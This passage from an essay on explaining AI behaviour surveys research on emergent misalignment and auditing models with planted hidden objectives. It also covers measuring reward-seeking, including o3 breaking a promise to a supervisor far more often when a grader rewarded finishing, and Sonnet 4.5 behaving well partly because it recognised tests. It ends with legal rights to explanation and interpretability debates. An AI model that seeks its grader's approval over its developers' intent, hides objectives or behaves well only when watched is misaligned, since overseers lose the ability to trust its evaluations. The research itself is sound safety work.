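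Vetter and colleagues tried to test this step. The developers of the models they studied have not published the pre-training data, so they searched a million documents from an open collection as a stand-in. The documents that most activated the harmful features contained recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. If such texts are the source of the misalignment, further training on them should produce it.

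Training on the documents themselves did not reliably produce misalignment. But when the researchers had a language model turn the same material into instructions and responses, training on those did produce misalignment, even in other models. The subject matter was therefore not enough, and the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing must have contributed. Wang and colleagues similarly found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

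Stories about villains may still have helped create the persona, despite this failure. Adding a few documents to a finished model is different from leaving all such documents out while the model is first learning to represent characters. Leaving them out would test the claim directly, but it requires pre-training a model twice.

| Proposed link | What researchers did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice causes broad misalignment | trained matched models on good and bad advice | tested, and it holds |
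| Bad advice strengthens persona features | compared features in those matched models | tested, and it holds |
| Persona features cause misaligned answers | raised and lowered the features | tested, but the effects vary by feature and model |
| Web texts about villains created the features | found the texts that activate them most | inferred |
| The same web texts can cause misalignment later | fine-tuned models on them | tested, and it mostly failed |

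Other researchers have looked for better evidence that the persona exists before fine-tuning. Most studies identify it in a model that is already misaligned, so the feature might only describe the result of fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a set of persona directions before any misaligned version has been trained, and compares it with random sets of the same size. Extracting the directions first makes it possible to distinguish a pre-existing cause from a description of the result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning can predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. This also suggests that the earlier model shapes the result, though a prediction is weaker evidence than an intervention.

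*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers an alternative to the idea that fine-tuning strengthens a persona. It proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. Researchers could test between the two accounts by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve the original model's answers when playing various characters. If the assistant still became misaligned while the other characters stayed distinct, such a collapse would not be necessary for misalignment. The paper describes this experiment but leaves it to future work.

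### Audits with a planted cause

Just as researchers plant hints in prompts to test a model's explanations, they can plant a cause in its training and ask other people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025. They trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it began to exploit others it had only read about.

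Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with a model, without being told its hidden objective. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not.

An auditor who notices that such a model puts chocolate in unsuitable recipes has found a behaviour. Realising that the model does whatever it thinks reward models like is a deeper finding, because it predicts oddities the auditor hasn't seen yet. Tracing this to the invented documents and the training that followed identifies the cause and lets the developer prevent the behaviour. The teams with access to the training data could search for the documents directly. The fourth team, which lacked that access, might have collected many odd recipes without learning that the documents existed.

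Anthropic later gave the same model to an AI agent with tools similar to those of the human teams. The company reports that the agent found the root cause in 13% of single investigations, and 42% of the time when the results of many investigations were combined.

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, is a larger successor. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation, and asking a model about its behaviour does not reveal it. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only needed the models' replies, especially those that used another model to generate a wide variety of prompts. Some tools gave good evidence on their own but did not make the agent more successful.

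This is compatible with the earlier exercise, in which the team without inside access failed, because the agent in AuditBench only has to name a behaviour, not find where it came from. Varied prompts are a good way of provoking a behaviour. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were the easiest to audit, and those trained on examples of the behaviour were harder, so the difficulty of an audit depends partly on how the behaviour was planted.

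Planted causes may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The difference shows even in the first few words of random text, and adding it to the model's activations makes the model write text similar to the fine-tuning data. An auditor with both versions of the model could therefore discover the subject of the planted data without seeing it. A trait that grew gradually over a long and varied training run may leave no such trace, and there may be no single document or task to find. Success on planted causes is thus only weak evidence that an auditor could have explained Mythos 5.

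### Does training teach a model to please its grader?

When no single training document explains a behaviour, the explanation may lie in what training rewards. Reinforcement learning makes whatever led to a high score more common. A model that tries to do what its developers want will often score well, but so will a reward-seeker, a model that tries to work out what the grader (the program that scores its answers) will accept. The two behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

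In one test, a user asked a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. This suggests that the model was seeking reward, but such tests are not conclusive, because a model may not mention the grader in its reasoning, or may treat an obvious hint as a trap. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues therefore changed what models believe about the grader by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

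They made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers some feature f and that another authority, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. Then

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when the other authority prefers it.

The documents have to include both authorities. In early experiments that included only one, models inferred that the others would like whatever style of code that one liked. As a result, a model guided only by users' preferences could appear to be following the grader.

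For example, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for its task. In one pair of copies, the first had a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, while the second had the reverse.

| Saved version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
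| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These versions came from a run that trained o3's abilities, without safety training. The same trend appeared in coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU law, changed comparatively little. A general increase in responsiveness to authorities therefore doesn't fully explain the trend. On some sets of tasks, though, the increase in the grader's gap was small or uncertain.

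Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority for all three on short programming problems, but on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model, which had favoured the grader before that training and had learned its new role poorly. This is plausible, and it means that a change in the gap is more informative than its size in a single model.

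Comparing early and late versions of o3 shows that further training increased the gap, but not which part of the training did so. Models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests provide more direct evidence. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average gap rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that this difference between the models matches Redwood's view of how thoroughly each had learned to cheat.

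The claim that reinforcement learning makes models seek reward would, if true, explain behaviour in many models at once. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a single attempt, made during a training course, and it doesn't undermine the measurements on o3. But it does suggest that the claim has exceptions, and that it should include, as a variable, some condition that differs between the two training runs.

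Variety in the training tasks may be one cause of reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at first.

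A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model can succeed at each task either with a trick that works only on that task or by working out what the grader wants (reward-seeking), which works on every task. Each trick starts out 1,024 times as common as reward-seeking, and there is enough training for 20 doublings. With one task, both strategies double 20 times, so the trick keeps its lead. With two tasks, each trick gets half the training and doubles 10 times, while reward-seeking still doubles 20 times. Reward-seeking therefore gains on each trick by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which makes them equally common. With four tasks, each trick doubles only five times, and reward-seeking ends up 32 times as common as each trick.

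Reward-seeking in this example both helps produce the model's answers and becomes more common through training. Betley (2026) argues in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* that researchers should look for more concepts like this, because a vocabulary that matches the dynamics of training might make models easier to predict and align. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that influences its actions and can gain or lose influence during training. If researchers could identify such patterns, they could connect a proximate explanation to an ultimate one using the same concepts. They would still face Franklin-Hall's question about which variables to allow, because training also favours the pattern "whatever gets a high score", which explains nothing.

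Olmo 3 would be a good model for testing whether task variety is the missing condition. Researchers could take the version published before reinforcement learning, train one copy on a few kinds of task and another on many, using the same amount of computing, and then measure the grader gap in each. If the gap grew only in the copy trained on many kinds of task, variety could help explain why o3 changed and Olmo did not.

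## When is a shallow explanation good enough?

Suppose the experiment on Olmo 3 showed that variety in the training tasks makes a model seek reward. Someone could still ask why companies train their models on varied tasks. The answer might be that customers want one model for many jobs, which also has a cause someone could ask about. Every cause has causes of its own, so nobody could finish an explanation that had to explain everything it cites. Even deep explanations leave something unexplained. People can use Newton's formula for a falling stone without knowing why the constant G in it has the value it has.

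Stopping after one step is therefore a fault in an explanation only when it is too early for the person who asked. There are several ways to decide what counts as too early.

### Three rules for stopping

One rule is to stop once the explanation accounts for the contrast. "People don't normally hold lionfish" fully explains why the classifier output "tench" rather than "lionfish", so the history of anglers' photographs would add nothing. The rule's weakness is that people can ask about an unhelpful contrast. Suppose the refused loan applicant, with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, asks why the bank approved a neighbour instead. The neighbour has the same debt and an income of 55, which answers the question, but the applicant still does not know that an income of 50 would have been enough.

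Another rule is to stop when the explanation supports the decision at hand. This allows very shallow explanations when little is at stake. Zerilli (2022) remarks in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that people who toss a coin to settle something unimportant never insist on a full account of its path first. But an explanation can support a good decision without being true, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights. People may also reuse an explanation later for a decision it does not support.

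The strictest rule is to stop explaining when further steps would no longer change any prediction that matters. Zerilli discusses a system that finds a link between asthma and recovery from pneumonia. Suppose a hospital's model rates a patient as low-risk, and the explanation is that the patient has asthma. That explanation may predict the model's scores very well, but the link probably exists because doctors treat pneumonia more aggressively in people with asthma. If the hospital used the scores to decide who could go home, these patients would lose the treatment that had made them look safe. Knowing about the treatment therefore reverses a prediction about the patients, even though it changes no prediction about the model's scores.

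This rule is hard to apply because nobody knows what the next step will reveal before taking it. A practical substitute is to list the plausible causes of whatever the explanation cites, and to stop only if the decision would be the same under all of them. In the pneumonia case, asthma might protect people, or it might get them better treatment. The hospital should act differently depending on which is true, so it has to find out.

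Sometimes an explanation is shallow because nobody knows enough to deepen it. Zerilli points out that a system may rely on a correlation that seems absurd and that existing knowledge cannot explain. Dismissing the correlation would be rash, since it may be a real discovery, but a reviewer who knows only that the system relied on it still can't tell whether the decision was justified.

### Can beliefs and goals justify a decision?

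Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is often enough for people to assess whether an automated decision was justified, even if the explanation is incomplete and does not describe how the network computed its output.

One argument for accepting shallow explanations is that a machine that takes over a person's job should be held to the same standards, unless there is a special reason to change them. If a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know what its members believed and what they were trying to protect, but they don't ask for brain scans. Brains are at least as hard to understand as neural networks, so opacity alone is no reason to demand deeper explanations of machines.

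Zerilli then argues that such explanations would be good enough even without the comparison to people, because they are brief and support predictions. Brevity lets the affected person understand the decision. Predictions test whether the stated reasons really produced it, since the same reasons should lead to the same decision if events were replayed. Both are necessary. Someone who ran an exact copy of the system, for example, could predict every decision without understanding any of them.

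The next premise is that it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to a machine. Zerilli takes this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people may treat anything as a rational agent if that helps them predict it. For example, someone can assume that a chess program wants to win, without deciding whether it has a mind, then rank its 20 or 30 possible moves and expect it to choose one of the best four.

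For a network that scores prisoners up for parole, the beliefs would be the facts about a prisoner and the generalisations the network learned in training. The goal would just be to assign a risk score. Suppose one generalisation is that people over 21 whose offence is above 8 on a 10-point seriousness scale are high-risk, and the others concern repeat offences and bad behaviour. Anyone can then predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 will get a low score. Real systems can be this predictable. Dressel and Farid found that they could predict a risk tool with 137 variables from a person's age and number of previous convictions.

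Finally, Zerilli argues that existing tools already provide such explanations. One of them, LIME, approximates a model's behaviour around a single input with a much simpler model. Its developers used it to show that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Snow is not a property of wolves, so the explanation "It believed that snow indicates a wolf" is enough to reject the classification as unjustified, even without knowing which units responded to the snow.

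The main objection to a shallow explanation is that it may not match what the system does. Zerilli answers that predictions based on the explanation only need to be as accurate as those based on the reasons human officials give, and that a supervised system (one trained to reproduce labelled examples) is too simple to hide its motives. But Zerilli accepts that it may be impossible to measure how well human reasons predict human decisions, in which case nobody can tell whether an explanation meets this standard.

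The assumption about hidden motives is also much weaker for language models that write their own reasons. Anthropic's July explanation for Mythos 5 was based on belief, and it fails by Zerilli's standard because adding signs that the target was real did not reduce the attacks. Under the argument, an explanation can leave out the mechanism, but somebody still has to test its predictions.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs accurately and still mislead. Zerilli imagines a model that scores prisoners using age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, but not race itself. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores well, and Zerilli considers it valuable because it reveals the correlation. But two prisoners of different races with the same age and record would get the same score. A lawyer who relied on the explanation might falsely accuse the developer of using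 race directly and overlook the better argument that the model's inputs put one group at a disadvantage.

An explanation short enough to use can also predict poorly. If forty facts contribute equally to a score, a list of three will predict it badly, but a list of all forty will be hard to use. Zerilli acknowledges this problem and says people need deeper explanations when short ones do not predict reliably, or when a system malfunctions and someone has to repair it.

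### What the law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

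One Austrian court ruled that CK could not tell from this how the company had arrived at its assessment. When she tried to have that ruling enforced, another court appointed an expert, who wanted far more detail. This included the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the scores calculated with the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the company's account.

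In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The judges held that a company cannot meet this duty just by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. They also held that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

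A vague summary does not meet the standard either. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score CK had received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the real result, and "equal weighting" did not explain this. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation is meant to enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

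The judges suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation that tells people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to the interventionist idea of explanation. Telling the loan applicant "at a debt of 15, you need an income of at least 50" would fit the judges' suggestion well. The bank's full rule is a formula, but it might also be acceptable because it is short enough to explain in a sentence.

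The judges did not adopt the expert's list as a general requirement. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful, but the affected person may not be able to check whether it is. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the person may see. A country cannot have a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets, as Austria did.

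Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation to explain the role of the AI system and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR's right, this one can apply when a loan officer makes the final decision using a model's score. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

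Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to postpone the main rules for such high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an overview by the privacy think tank FPF. However, the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not list Article 86 among the exceptions to the general start date of 2 August 2026.

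A lender might still dispute this, because the postponed rules include the ones that determine which systems count as high-risk. The Act's duty to tell people when a high-risk system is used in decisions about them also has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026). Until it ends, people may have a right to an explanation under the Act without the lender telling them about it.

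### Useful results or full understanding?

Interpretability researchers have a similar disagreement about when to stop. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's team gave up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team proposed judging research by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for the goal of making advanced AI safe. It recommended starting with simple methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and designing complicated ones only if those fail.

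The leading example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) came from Anthropic. In tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern linked to this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda presented this as a case where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

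Steering can have side effects, so 8% may not be the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave outside tests. But the exact figure mattered little for the decision. A one-step explanation, that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, was enough to show that nobody should rely on the 0% figure.

The team also described its disappointment with a more ambitious project. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring how accurately their features reproduced a model's activations. It could reduce the error, but it did not know how small the error had to be, or what a given error meant for anyone's understanding of the model. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget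 information.

Experiments from 2026 support the team's demand for comparisons with simple methods. Karvonen and colleagues found that their descriptions of activations added nothing beyond what the text alone provided, and AuditBench's agent did best with tools that needed only the model's replies. Researchers who judged the descriptions only by how sensible they sounded would have missed both results.

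Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal of mechanistic understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares experiments on a model's behaviour to finding a software fault by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can expose many wrong assumptions at once. Mechanistic understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model that behaves well might be doing so only to avoid detection. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it will fail on a future model.

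Gao's best evidence is that circuits have become much simpler. GPT-2's circuit for choosing between two names has over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team trained new models in which most connections are absent, and could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and units. The circuits still worked when the researchers replaced everything else with its average activation over all the training text, a slightly stricter test than the one used for GPT-2. But these models were designed to be easy to interpret, which Gao acknowledges makes the comparison harder. Gao also admits that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

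Kästner and Crook give a further reason to want mechanistic understanding, which is that nobody can test a system on every possible input. If a model passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that its failure rate p is below about 0.3%, because

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 when p ≈ 0.003.

A shallow explanation is good enough only for inputs like those in the tests. Testing CLIP on a thousand ordinary photographs of apples would not have revealed that it can mistake an apple with a label on it for a phone. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine an airport weapons scanner with a similar weakness.

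The CLIP case supports looking inside a model more strongly than it supports understanding the whole model. Researchers explained CLIP's error with its units for written words and did not need to understand the rest of the network. But they could not have used those units to rule out unrelated weaknesses, which an airport would also need to know about.

A sceptical reader of Gao's post doubted that researchers could ever be certain about even one answer, because they would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model could overturn it. The reader had once hoped for good approximate arguments, but had become less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the correct answer. If researchers settle for partial arguments, the reader added, it is unclear how their approach differs from the pragmatic one.

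The pragmatic approach has also drawn criticism. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, so a demand for foreseeable benefits might have stopped them. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability tools by improvement on a chosen measure, because this may reward higher scores rather than understanding. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports DeepMind's change of direction but warns that a proxy task tends to drift from the real goal as researchers optimise for it. Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% illustrates this danger, because the test was meant to measure alignment but had come to measure how well the model recognised tests.

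A useful result can also make it harder to notice that an explanation is wrong. Che and Li's result from strong steering would be enough for someone who only wanted a more cautious model. But it doesn't explain why the model normally declines questions, because the feature had almost no effect within its normal range.

The two sides disagree mainly about which predictions matter. DeepMind's approach suits predictions that researchers can check now. Gao, Kästner and Crook care about behaviour that nobody has yet observed, and they are right that tests on familiar inputs can't rule it out. But no existing method can rule it out for a large model, so anyone who has to decide now can't wait for full understanding. If one rare failure would be unacceptable, the safer response is to limit what the model can do.

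### One refused loan, three stopping points

The loan applicant, the auditor and the developer all want to know why the bank's model refused the loan, but they have different decisions to make. The model approves a loan if income − 2 × debt is at least 20. The applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 15, which gives 10.

To decide whether to challenge the refusal or apply again later, the applicant needs the figures the bank used and the two cut-offs, which are an income of at least 50 at the current debt or a debt of at most 10 at the current income. Suppose the figures include a car loan of 5 that the applicant has already repaid. The correct debt is then 10, the result is 40 − 20 = 20, and the model would have approved the loan. The applicant can ask for a correction without knowing how the bank trained the model. Someone who plans to save for two years before applying again also needs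 to know whether the bank expects to change the rule.

The auditor has to decide whether the bank treats people fairly, and can't do that from one applicant's cut-offs. Suppose the model refuses people from one district twice as often as others. The auditor can change only the district on copies of their applications and run the model again. If no decision changes, the district has no direct effect, and the difference must come from incomes and debts. The explanation "It refuses people from that district" would then predict decisions accurately but give the wrong cause, like the explanation that cited race.

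The auditor cannot stop there, because the rule may still be unfair. If the model counted debt once instead of twice, the applicant's result would be 40 − 15 = 25, enough for approval. So the auditor has to check whether people with such debts fail to repay more often. The bank's recent records may not show this, because people it refused never had a loan to repay. The auditor may need records from before the bank used the model. If those records justify counting debt twice, the auditor can stop. If the model were a neural network instead of a two-number rule, the auditor would have to test many more combinations of facts, but might still not need to know what each unit does.

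If the records do not justify the rule, the developer has to repair the model, and needs to know where the double weight came from. Suppose the bank trained the model on loans from a single year, when high interest rates made debts unusually hard to repay. The developer could lower the weight by hand, but the next version would learn the double weight again from the same records, so adding loans from other years would be a better repair.

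In a neural network, the developer would also have to check that other parts of the network do not compensate for the change, and test unusual applications, such as one from a self-employed person who made a loss. If the repaired model behaves as predicted in these tests, the developer can stop investigating. Somebody could still ask why interest rates were high that year, but the answer would not change the repair.
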